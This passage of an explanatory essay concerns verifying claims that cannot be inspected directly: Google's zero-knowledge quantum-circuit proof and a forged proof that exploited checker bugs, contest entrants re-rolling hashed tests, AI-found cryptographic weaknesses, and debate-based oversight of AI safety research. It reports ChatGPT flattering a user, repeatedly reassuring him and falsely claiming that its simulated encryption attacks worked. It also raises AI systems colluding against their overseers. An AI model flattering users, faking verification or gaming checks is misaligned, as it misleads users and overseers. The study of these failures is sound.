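0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 1 in 10³⁹

An error rate of 1% is low enough, because it would make the whole attack fail at most 1% of the time. The cost of the attack then follows from published methods:

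(2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) × 28 ≈ 81 million Toffoli gates

The 3 × 2¹⁶ covers looking up points computed in advance. The total is comfortably below the 90 million that Google announced.

The proof does not cover hardware. Google's figure of 500,000 physical qubits assumes an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a control system that reacts in 10 microseconds. On those assumptions, the attack would take about 20 minutes, or about 9 if the attacker did half the work beforehand. Google's best processor has 105 physical qubits, according to Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

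Other assumptions give very different estimates. Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* describes a more efficient way to correct errors in other types of quantum computer, which Caltech researchers announced the same week. They estimated that as few as 10,000 physical qubits could break a similar key, though more slowly. A proof about a circuit cannot show which estimate is closer to what engineers will build, or when they will build it.

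In *Two physics experiment questions*, the cryptographer Peter Gutmann (2026) wrote that if Google's claim were true, the company could just publish a transaction signed with the key of Satoshi, Bitcoin's founder. Such a transaction would be overwhelming evidence that someone could break the encryption, but Google had not claimed to own a machine that could. Gutmann also complained that Google had presented its claim in a way that nobody could challenge. By the time he wrote this in late May, someone had already successfully challenged the proof.

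### A valid proof of an impossible circuit

On 17 April Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits published his own proof. It certified a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's original verification code accepted it. Such a circuit is impossible, because point addition requires Toffoli gates or something equivalent.

Ryan had found two kinds of mistake in Google's checking program. For each operation, the program looked up which counter to increase and then which action to perform, but it never checked that the operation's code was one of the 18 it recognised. With a carefully chosen invalid code, the first lookup extended into the second, so the program performed a Toffoli gate without counting it. Ryan's circuit actually used almost 6 million Toffoli gates.

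The program also let a gate use the same qubit as both input and output. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. If all three are the same qubit, a 1 becomes 0 and a 0 stays 0, which erases the qubit's value. Quantum gates have to be reversible, so no quantum computer could have run Ryan's circuit as written.

The cryptography had worked correctly. SP1 proved that the checking program accepted the circuit, but the program should have rejected it. Like OPERA's six sigma, the figure of 1 in 10³⁹ covered only random error in the tests. If there is a 1% chance that a checking program contains a serious bug and that a dishonest claimant has found it, a valid proof has a likelihood ratio of at most 100, however many tests the program runs.

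On 15 April, two days before Ryan's account appeared, Babbush and colleagues posted a corrected version with new proofs for the same circuits. The new proofs are good evidence that the circuits had not depended on the bugs, and Ryan agreed that Google's scientific claims were unaffected.

Ryan could find the mistakes only because Google had published the checking program and clear instructions for using it. He suspects the programmers turned off some safety checks because every extra step adds to the computing time needed to produce a proof.

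### Two months of secrecy

On 1 June, 63 days after Google's announcement, a French researcher published a circuit that nearly matched Google's. Schrottenloher's *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) uses about 1.5% more qubits and slightly fewer Toffoli gates, and explains the circuit in full. Bischoff's statement that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days is inconsistent with these dates. An open preprint on the same problem, *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (2026), did appear in April, but it focused on saving qubits and did not match Google's combination of few qubits and few gates.

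Craig Gidney, who had found Google's method, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. Gidney (2026) explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the team had revealed the main idea four months before its announcement, in a paper about a different quantum algorithm that also needed more efficient multiplication. Schrottenloher had read that paper and "put two and two together".

An open contest called ECDSA.Fail soon went further. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that more than 100 people and their AI agents competed to design the most efficient circuit for point addition. The best July entry solved a slightly easier problem, in which one of the two points is known in advance, so Long and colleagues adapted it to do the same job as Google's circuit.

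| Circuit for one point addition | Method | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | Hidden | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | Hidden | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | Open | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| ECDSA.Fail, adapted | Open | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

The groups count these resources slightly differently, so small differences between their estimates mean little. Others have used fewer qubits but far more gates. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) reduces the number of qubits to 835, but the whole attack needs about 2 billion Toffoli gates.

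Gidney now thinks researchers should "just publish openly", and he gives three reasons. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and ECDSA.Fail began as a direct result of Google's paper. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. And if a suitable quantum computer already existed, criminals would learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the method.

These arguments count more against announcing a secret than against keeping one. If Google had said nothing, the method might have stayed hidden for longer, but the people responsible for replacing the encryption would have gone on using an estimate that was far too high. The proof gave them a better estimate, though it also gave everyone else a hint about the method.

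Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how long the repair takes. Ryan says the usual practice for software is to wait 30 days after a fix becomes available before publishing the details. Two months of secrecy could be enough for a software flaw, but the US standards agency's draft timetable allows this kind of encryption until 2035, so the secret would have had to last for years to protect the switch. Fortunately, nobody yet had a quantum computer that could run the method.

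AI may make such secrets even shorter-lived, though the evidence from the contest is mixed. According to Long and colleagues, no agent found the design behind the biggest savings before Schrottenloher published it, a few days after the contest began. Agents quickly improved it once it was public. By October, language models had gone further. In tests described in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), the models proposed circuits and a separate program checked them. One search produced a new design for modular inversion, usually the part of point addition that needs the most computing resources.

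### What other researchers lose

Bischoff mainly objects that hiding a method contradicts the principles of science, because nobody else can use the knowledge. Ryan similarly thinks that people can learn from a zero-knowledge proof how urgent a repair is, but that it can't replace eventual disclosure. Mathematicians could at least try to rewrite OpenAI's barely readable Navier–Stokes proof, but nobody outside Google's team could study Google's circuit.

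Keeping a method for attacking encryption secret is partly meant to stop others from building on it. But defenders also need to know how far the resources needed for an attack could fall. Within eight weeks of Schrottenloher's paper, contest entries had cut the product of qubits and gates to half of Google's figure for its easier version of the problem. If everyone had kept their methods secret, a bank or cryptocurrency could have relied on Google's March estimate for much longer than was justified. An institution that accepts a hidden result can reduce this risk by asking the claimant to set a date for publishing the method.

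### Which AI results could take this form

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check a computation without seeing inside it, roughly as a blind test does for a device. The result has to be a file that a program can accept or reject. Circuits like those of Gu and colleagues qualify. So does a Lean proof, since a company could prove that Lean's kernel had accepted it without showing anyone the proof itself. An attack on a public program could also qualify if the checker can run the program and detect that the attack worked. Succinct's *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat* describes Google's proof as the first to disclose a new vulnerability in this way. Succinct makes SP1 and has an interest in promoting it, but its claim that such proofs have become much easier to produce is probably right.

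This kind of proof would not work for the health ministry's drug, because the drug needs tests in patients. A company could prove that a hidden set of trial data passed a statistical test, but not that the data came from real patients. Schön's invented data could have passed such a test. Proving that a policy is wise would be even harder, because people would first have to agree on what the program should count as wise.

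Anthropic and OpenAI took another route later in 2026, when they reported flaws in encryption to governments in confidence.

Even for suitable claims, fooling the checker may be easier than producing the result. The ECDSA.Fail contest used Google's method of generating tests from a hash of the circuit. Entrants could change the hash, and therefore the tests, by adding operations that did nothing, and repeat this until their circuit passed or scored better. Long and colleagues classified 400 accepted changes and found that 19 only changed the tests in this way.

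The adapted circuit in the table gave wrong answers on about 0.19% of 100,000 random inputs, which is within the 1% error rate that Google's guarantee allows. A circuit with that 0.19% error rate passes 9,024 random tests only about once in 31 million attempts, but a computer can make that many attempts. A perfect score on 9,024 tests is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, so Long and colleagues retested a sample of circuits on 50,000 inputs that entrants could not choose.

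To test a hidden circuit, an institution can require the claimant to publish the circuit's fingerprint first. The institution then announces a random number, which the checker uses to generate the tests. The claimant can't keep starting again until the tests happen to miss the errors, because the circuit is fixed before anyone knows the tests. A circuit that was wrong on 1% of inputs would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 tests.

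Fresh tests would not have stopped Ryan, because the circuit gave correct answers and only its reported resource use was false. AI systems can also find bugs like the one Ryan exploited, and a checker written for a single claim has been scrutinized much less than Lean's kernel. The institution could publish the checker and invite people to attack it before relying on the result. It could also require the claimant to pass a second checker written by different programmers, as the Lean community did for the Riemann hypothesis. Two programs written separately are unlikely to mishandle the same invalid code in the same way.

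## Two reports to governments that AI had found flaws in encryption

Google published a proof that its secret circuit existed, but two reports to governments that AI had found flaws in encryption came with no public proof. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who had been talking to ChatGPT, made the first report in May 2025, and it was false. Anthropic and OpenAI made the second in 2026, and American and British officials treated it as genuine.

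### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported Brooks's story in the New York Times in August 2025, after he gave them his whole conversation with ChatGPT. Brooks was 47, lived near Toronto and had no mathematical training. After his young son showed him a video that mentioned pi, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number, then offered some loose thoughts about numbers and time, which ChatGPT praised. Over the next 21 days he spent about 300 hours in the conversation and came to believe that he and ChatGPT had founded a new branch of mathematics.

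ChatGPT told him that the theory could break the encryption that protects the internet, and that he had a duty to warn people. He wrote to security agencies in Canada and the United States, among others. Almost nobody answered, but a mathematician at a US federal agency replied and asked for proof.

Brooks tried to check the discovery by asking ChatGPT more than 50 times whether it was real, and it reassured him every time. But all those answers came from the same conversation, which by then held hundreds of thousands of words treating the theory as true. A language model continues the text it has been given, so each reassurance made the next more likely, and fifty of them were little more evidence than one. ChatGPT also said the experts were silent because the findings were so serious.

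ChatGPT reported that its simulated attacks on encryption had worked, but Brooks could not read the code well enough to see that the simulations showed nothing. Terence Tao told the Times that a model asked to verify something in code will often take the easiest path and cheat.

Brooks stopped believing the theory after he described it in a fresh conversation to a different model, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero. He went back to ChatGPT, which now admitted that it had made things up.

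The fresh start seems to have mattered more than the choice of model. Hill and Freedman tested this by giving Gemini and Anthropic's Claude the original conversation to continue from the middle, and both went along with the theory much as ChatGPT had.

### A cold reading and a harder test

A guide for people in Brooks's position appeared the following month on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) advises them to start by giving a written summary of their idea to a model that has never seen it, with its memory switched off. The suggested prompt does not reveal that the idea is the user's own, because models tend to encourage authors. The guide also advises readers to decide how much weight to give the answer before they see it, and not to show a bad review to the original chatbot, which will probably persuade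 them to dismiss it.

The second step is to state a specific, measurable prediction, register it publicly and run an experiment that could prove it wrong. One commenter objected that plenty of good science involves no hypothesis or experiment, and that it is better to ask whether the person knows the current state of the field. This is right as philosophy of science, but someone three weeks into a conversation like Brooks's can easily believe they know the field because the chatbot has told them so, and they would find a failed prediction harder to explain away.

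There is no reliable count of how many people send such claims to scientists and agencies. According to the guide, many more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs, and scientists are receiving an unprecedented number of these claims, but it gives no figures. LessWrong's moderators reject enough posts of this kind to have a standard label for them, "LLM sycophancy trap".

A fresh model's approval after a cold reading is reason enough for one person to stop and think, but not for a government to act. If one claimed breakthrough in 10,000 is real, and the model approves 80% of real ones and 5% of false ones, an approved claim has less than a 0.2% chance of being true.

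Claims to have broken encryption allow a much better test. The security of RSA, a widely used system, depends on the difficulty of finding the two primes that were multiplied to produce a very large number. The agency can choose two secret primes, multiply them and send the claimant the product, which has 617 digits for a common key size. If the claimant sends back the primes, the agency confirms them by multiplying. Nobody has to read the theory, and the agency could run the test automatically through a web page, so testing 10,000 claimants would take hardly more work than testing ten. The test is also fair to an unknown amateur who happens to be right.

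A claimant can fail this test and still have found something important, because an attack might be far faster than any known method yet need more computing power than its discoverer owns. The agency could offer numbers of several sizes and compare the claimant's time on the largest one they can manage with the time the best public method would take. This would still miss some attacks, including one that Anthropic published in November 2026.

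### The lattice papers

Governments have been preparing to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography because a large quantum computer could break both. NIST, the US standards agency, has chosen replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of the main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

The problem behind them resembles school algebra with mistakes added. Suppose that x and y are secret whole numbers, and that

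x + 2y = 8

3x + y = 9

The answer is x = 2 and y = 3. If someone publishes the totals as 9 and 8 instead, each wrong by one, the same algebra gives x = 1.4 and y = 3.8. Anyone can try the nearby whole numbers when there are only two unknowns, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the secret when there are hundreds and the arithmetic keeps only remainders.

Using new coefficients for every equation would make the keys very long, so ML-KEM and ML-DSA work in blocks of 256 equations. They produce each block from a single row of numbers, shifting the row along and changing some signs to get the next equation. Cryptographers call such lattices "structured", and had long wondered whether an attacker could exploit the pattern.

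An unreleased Claude model found a way to do so, in theory, with a quantum computer. For blocks of length n, and a fixed number of blocks, the number of steps in the new attack grows roughly like

n^(log n)

If we ignore constants and take logarithms to base 2, the attack takes 2⁶⁴ steps when n is 256 and 2⁸¹ when n is 512. An attack that takes 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². So lengthening the blocks adds much less security than cryptographers had thought.

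The standards remain safe because the constants in the attack's formula are so large. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the weakest versions in use. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still infeasible. The standards also increase security by adding more blocks of length 256 rather than making the blocks longer, so the formula's advantage for long blocks does not apply to them.

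The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. According to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026), Anthropic shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Anthropic published four papers on 30 November, after a weekend of rumours that an AI laboratory had broken the internet's encryption. CIRG released its assessment the same day. It expects others to improve the attack, but leaves open whether the improvements will ever make it practical.

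Lean had checked the proofs, but a proof that an attack needs about n^(log n) steps does not give the number needed against a real key, so people had to work that out. The group published its estimate, which others could test. On 1 December Keegan Ryan, who had forged a proof in the Google case, reached the same practical conclusion and, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), told people who already use the standards to do nothing for now.

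Anthropic also told the group that it had found no better non-quantum attacks on the main lattice systems, and no better quantum attacks on the unstructured ones. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the model tried, since a failed attempt by 10,000 agents over a month is much stronger evidence than a failed attempt over an afternoon. The group therefore asked AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

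### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, issued a joint statement with two other federal bodies. They said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". This was more worrying than the papers, but the agencies gave almost no detail. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that day that outsiders could not tell whether the statement referred to the lattice research.

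On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms. "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," he said (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

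On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they were the source. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

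The next day, VandeHei (2026) added in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had been discussing their progress with the government since the summer. According to the article, they had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that is right, the companies might have failed the 617-digit test themselves.

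VandeHei reports that the NSA had also asked the laboratories to pause this research, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story carried in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement, and they endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries.

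Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve cryptography, fell by more than 10% on 3 December, to under $51,000, according to Tangermann's *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (2026). By 5 December it was below $41,000, about half its price a month earlier, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

The fall is weak evidence that the weaknesses are serious, because most traders knew no more about them than anyone else. Some of it also had other causes. Mawson (2026), in *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption*, cites a $6.3 billion hack of the exchange Binance in October, doubts about US regulation and expectations about interest rates. But the fall does show that a vague warning can cause the kind of damage Google had tried to avoid with its zero-knowledge proof.

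### What an outsider can infer

| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Available to the public | Four papers and machine-checked proofs | Short statements |
| Known checkers | The 21-member review group, Ryan and anyone else who is able | The NSA and perhaps the NCSC |
| Open to challenge | The proofs, the formal statements and the cost estimate | Almost nothing |
| Reasonable conclusion | The attack is real in theory and does not threaten the current standards | Some encryption in wide use is weaker than people thought |

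Someone who doubts the review group can redo its calculation. Because the members' names are public, they can also ask whether any member has an interest in the answer. The members risk their reputations among colleagues who can check their work.

For the undisclosed weaknesses, an outsider has to count independent sources, and there are fewer than there seem to be. The companies told the NSA, which told the NCSC through classified channels. Whitehouse's public remarks don't show whether British mathematicians then worked through the method themselves or he was passing on what the Americans had told him. If the mathematicians did work through it, their verdict is a real second check, because a mathematical argument is equally open to anyone who has it. If Whitehouse was passing on the American account, his confirmation adds very little, just as Dennis Montgomery's claim was no stronger for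 having come through the head of the CIA.

Secrecy kept critics away from Montgomery and the oil detector, but in this case some very good critics seem to have had access. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses promptly and have worked closely with the government ever since, and the NSA is one of the few organisations in the world that could tell a real attack from a false one.

How much the second report adds to the first depends on whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, which they do not say. If they did, and neither knew of the other's work, that is strong evidence that the weaknesses are real, because two separate mistakes would be unlikely to produce the same supposed flaw. If they found different weaknesses, each still needs its own check, and the second report only makes it more believable that AI models can find such things.

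Even if both companies reported the same weakness, their reports might not be fully independent. The two companies train their models on much of the same text, and their researchers read the same papers and sometimes change employers. Both companies were also talking to the same agency. Suppose each company would report a real weakness 90% of the time and a nonexistent one 5% of the time, so that one report has a likelihood ratio of 18. Two independent reports would have a combined ratio of 18 × 18 = 324. But if half of each company's false reports came from errors that both companies made together, the combined ratio would be only about 32, less than twice the ratio for one report.

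The companies' actions are further evidence. They now plan to replace their own encryption by the first half of 2027, rather than "several years out". A company that knew its claim was empty would have little reason to take on this work, although both would have had to do it eventually, and the announcement makes their models look powerful. Six other large technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, have endorsed faster migration, but this is even weaker evidence because they could support it because of quantum computers without having seen the findings.

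Together, the evidence makes it very likely that at least one real weakness exists, but gives an outsider much less idea of how bad it is. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness and said it would remain "the domain of national security", which fits VandeHei's account of an attack that needs enormous computing power.

The NSA's guidance offers only ambiguous clues about which algorithm might be weak. The agency told operators of classified and military networks to remove several methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had broken them, and it had never approved them for those networks. It also accepted a larger version of RSA as a stopgap, so it probably did not expect that version to be broken soon. But if the agency were trying to hide which algorithm was weak, it might have written its guidance to avoid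 revealing it.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST should speak for the government instead of the NSA. The first suggestion is good and practical. Several members of the review group kept the lattice drafts confidential for two weeks, so the government could show some of them the undisclosed method on similar terms and let them publish a verdict on how serious it is, without the method. The public would then have an opinion from people who do not depend on the NSA, though a few more people would know the secret.

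### Is faster migration worth it anyway?

These claims came with a public request to move to post-quantum encryption sooner. That looks like a no-regret action, one worth taking whether or not the claim proves true, because quantum computers had already made the move necessary. In June 2026 President Trump had ordered federal agencies to finish by 2035, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Britain wanted its highest-priority systems done by the end of 2030. Around 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse, and most of the public will get the rest through automatic updates.

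This also helps explain the apparent conflict in the American announcements. In the joint statement, the NSA and the other two bodies wrote that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA on its own urged operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their migration, and said the discoveries pose a "significant threat" when combined with advances in quantum computing. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presents the conflict as a disagreement between the agencies.

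The NSA signed both statements, and they can both be true. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later. A secret is therefore at risk if

years it must stay secret + years the migration takes > years until someone can break the encryption

This rule comes from the mathematician Michele Mosca. If a military plan must stay secret for 20 years and migrating the network takes five years, messages sent near the end of the migration are at risk from any attack that becomes possible within 25 years. An operator in that position should hurry even if no attack is possible today, but one whose messages only need to stay secret for a week can wait.

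Still, the wording was poor. A threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could be immediate and narrow, or widespread and slow, and readers could not tell which. The NSA's advice was mainly for classified and military networks, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that it came just before a 1 January deadline in the agency's own rules. Many companies and bitcoin holders nevertheless took it as a warning to them.

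Migration may be a no-regret action, but doing it faster costs extra. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal systems, apart from national security ones, would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. Nobody has published a comparable figure for a faster move. Rushing means replacing equipment early, taking skilled people off other security work, and risking mistakes. Ryan warned users of the new standards that they were more likely to lose secrets by changing keys in a rush than through the lattice attack.

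Suppose a bank can migrate over five years for $20 million or in two years for $30 million, and the faster schedule adds a 1% chance of an error costing $200 million. The faster schedule then costs an extra $12 million on average. If a successful attack during the three years gained would cost the bank $1 billion, the faster schedule is worth it if the chance of such an attack is above 1.2%. The bank does not need to know which algorithm is weak, but it does need some idea of how soon an attack could come, and the officials have not shared theirs. The NCSC, which knows at least that the discovery is valid, has not changed its 2030 deadline.

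If the warning is false, the bank will have wasted about $12 million but will have new encryption that it needed anyway. The health ministry that built factories for a useless drug would have lost $500 million and gained nothing. So the bank can reasonably act on much weaker evidence than the ministry.

Moving to the new standards carries some risk too, because the main ones use structured lattices, and Anthropic's papers lowered confidence in their long-term security. CIRG still recommends continuing the move, since a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can support and to build systems that let them replace an algorithm quickly. It also encourages hybrids, which protect each message with two methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If each method had an independent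 5% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. Pairing a lattice method with elliptic curves protects against an ordinary attack on the lattice, but a quantum computer would break the elliptic curves, leaving only the lattice method to protect the message. NIST's backup standard, HQC, uses different mathematics from the lattice methods and is also meant to resist quantum computers.

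The reported request to pause research is much harder to justify without knowing what the companies found. A pause may keep a dangerous method away from thieves, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. But if the weaknesses are minor, a pause needlessly delays useful research, and if they are serious, defenders lose time while researchers elsewhere continue. A pause could also make the next claim harder to check. The review group had used AI models to improve the lattice attack before it could say how little threat the attack posed, and Anthropic and OpenAI are now adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

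## Safety research done by AI: when the judge knows less than the claimant

The NSA employs mathematicians who can test a reported attack on encryption, but a laboratory that uses AI for safety research may have nobody as able to judge the results. Suppose its AI reports that a new training method makes the next model safe to release. The AI has run 1,000 experiments and written 400 pages about them, and it puts the chance of a serious hidden fault at 0.1%. The laboratory's researchers have a month to decide whether to believe the claim.

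Institutions can test the new model, but the worst failures may appear only after release. If the model passes 10,000 tests without a dangerous mistake, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, because a model with that failure rate would have a 5% chance of passing them all. Over a billion tasks, that rate would produce 300,000 dangerous mistakes. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model might behave well in a test and badly once it controls a company's finances, and nobody can find that out without giving it that control.

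The older model may also share the fault it is checking for in its successor. The laboratory probably trained both models on similar text and human ratings. If the raters rewarded answers that merely looked careful, the older model may have learned to write careful-looking reports and may overlook the same fault in its successor.

An AI's safety assessment could be wrong even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines a plan to automate alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Under the plan, developers hand over most of the research once AI agents outperform people at every relevant task. The agents eventually produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. The paper argues that this assessment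 could be "catastrophically misleading" even without sabotage. Much of the research depends on judgments that are hard to supervise, so human work contains undetected errors too. But according to the paper, errors in the AI's work are likely to be harder to find, partly because people may be unable to follow some of the arguments.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The plan depends on people recognising good research that they could not have done themselves. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks they usually can. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that research experience shows that checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Some of the human cases support him. Two physicists found Schön's duplicated curves in one night, and Jules Horowitz exposed the oil detector with a bent ruler.

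Christiano was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky had argued in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people cannot check the plans of an AI that understands the world better than they do. His example is that someone in the thirteenth century could study every part of an air conditioner's design and still not see why the air comes out cold, because it relies on physics they don't know. He also thinks AI safety researchers have no way to recognise real progress, so an extra billion dollars would produce mostly noise.

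But someone in the thirteenth century could switch the air conditioner on and feel the cold air, which would let them check the result without understanding the design. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when switching the machine on is itself dangerous, which is what he fears about powerful AI.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues from household objects in *my ai model delta compared to christiano*. He expects that if he researched his keyboard, chair or refrigerator, he would find a flaw he would have paid to avoid. A badly placed screen gives people a sore neck hours later, and they may never work out why. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers do not notice. Wentworth thinks a laboratory that delegates safety research to AI will be in the buyer's position, and will get work that is good only in the ways the laboratory knows how to check.

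Several readers replied that Christiano had claimed only that checking is easier than producing, not that it is easy. For example, someone who overlooks a flaw in a chair would probably have built a worse chair. Wentworth answered that delegation fails if even one property is both essential for safety and hard to check.

If checking safety research takes less work than producing it, the laboratory should probably let the AI do the research. But it also needs to know how many serious errors its checks would miss, which it can't learn by comparing the two amounts of work. A missed error could lead the laboratory to release a dangerous model, and it may not be able to undo the release.

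The laboratory could refuse any argument it cannot follow. People deal with the halting problem in computing the same way. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop, but writing one that does is easy, so a customer who needs a program that stops can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop. This rule would protect the laboratory from obscure arguments, but not from an argument that seems clear and contains a hidden mistake.

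Hidden mistakes favour the claimant, because the checker has to search the whole report to find them. If the 400-page report makes 20 claims a page and a researcher can check 100 claims a day, checking them all takes 80 working days. But once someone points to a particular mistake, confirming it may take minutes. The AI model that Nie and colleagues tested on mathematics was also much better at judging specific alleged errors than whole solutions. The laboratory therefore needs a way to work out where in the report to look.

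### A weak verifier and a strong prover

Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s using interactive proofs, like the one that tests whether someone knows a private key. In these proofs, even a prover with unlimited computing power can't reliably fool a verifier that has very little.

A colour-blind person can use an interactive proof to check that two balls have different colours. She holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then she shows them again and asks the prover whether she swapped them. A prover who sees no difference between the balls can only guess. After 20 correct answers, she can be almost certain that there is a difference, although she still can't see it.

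The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a simple test of this type in the 1970s, for checking the product of two matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices A and B with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications by the usual method. Suppose a prover hands over a matrix C and says that it equals AB. The verifier can check this as follows:

1. Toss a coin *n* times to make a random list *r* of zeros and ones.
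2. Multiply B by *r*, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by *r*.
4. Reject C if the answers from steps 2 and 3 differ.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only n² multiplications, so each trial takes about 3n².

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover gives the last number as 51.

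| Random list *r* | A × (B × *r*) | C × *r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

The test catches the error whenever the second coin comes up 1, which is half the time. It does at least this well for any wrong product, however large the matrices are. If C is wrong, then AB − C contains a number *d* that is not zero. Take the row that contains *d*. When the verifier multiplies this row by the random list, the result is

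*d* × (the coin for *d*'s column) + (a total that depends on the other coins)

Once the other coins have landed, the total is fixed. Changing the last coin from 0 to 1 adds *d*, so the result can be zero for at most one of the two values. Each trial therefore misses a wrong product at most half the time, and the chance that 20 independent trials all miss it is at most

1/2²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

which is just under one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the usual multiplication takes a trillion steps and the 20 trials take about 6 billion, or roughly 170 times fewer. The verifier does not have to trust the prover, but the prover must hand over C before the verifier tosses the coins.

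Longer exchanges of questions and answers can check much harder claims. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time. One example is working out which player wins under perfect play, for many board games.

Random checks are much less effective on the safety report. Freivalds's test works because a single wrong number in C affects the answer for at least half of the possible lists. One faulty experiment among 1,000 leaves the other 999 looking fine, so if the laboratory repeated 20 experiments chosen at random, it would miss the faulty one 98% of the time.

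### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed letting a second AI look for the flaw. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either of them decides which one wins. Developers would reward the winner during training. Debate is one method of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that know or can do more than their supervisors.

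Debate can also narrow a long argument to a single step. The first AI divides its case into ten parts, and the second picks a part to dispute. The first AI then divides that part into ten, and they continue until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to assess. An argument with 1,000 steps takes three rounds, and one with a million takes six.

In the laboratory's case, the second AI might say that experiment 212 tested the new model on examples from its training data. The judge could check this by comparing the test examples with the training data, without reading the other 999 experiments.

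Having one AI argue against another's claim depends on an opponent that can find the flaw and has a reason to report it. Yudkowsky doubts that developers can count on such an opponent, because he thinks sufficiently advanced AIs would cooperate with one another instead of competing.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

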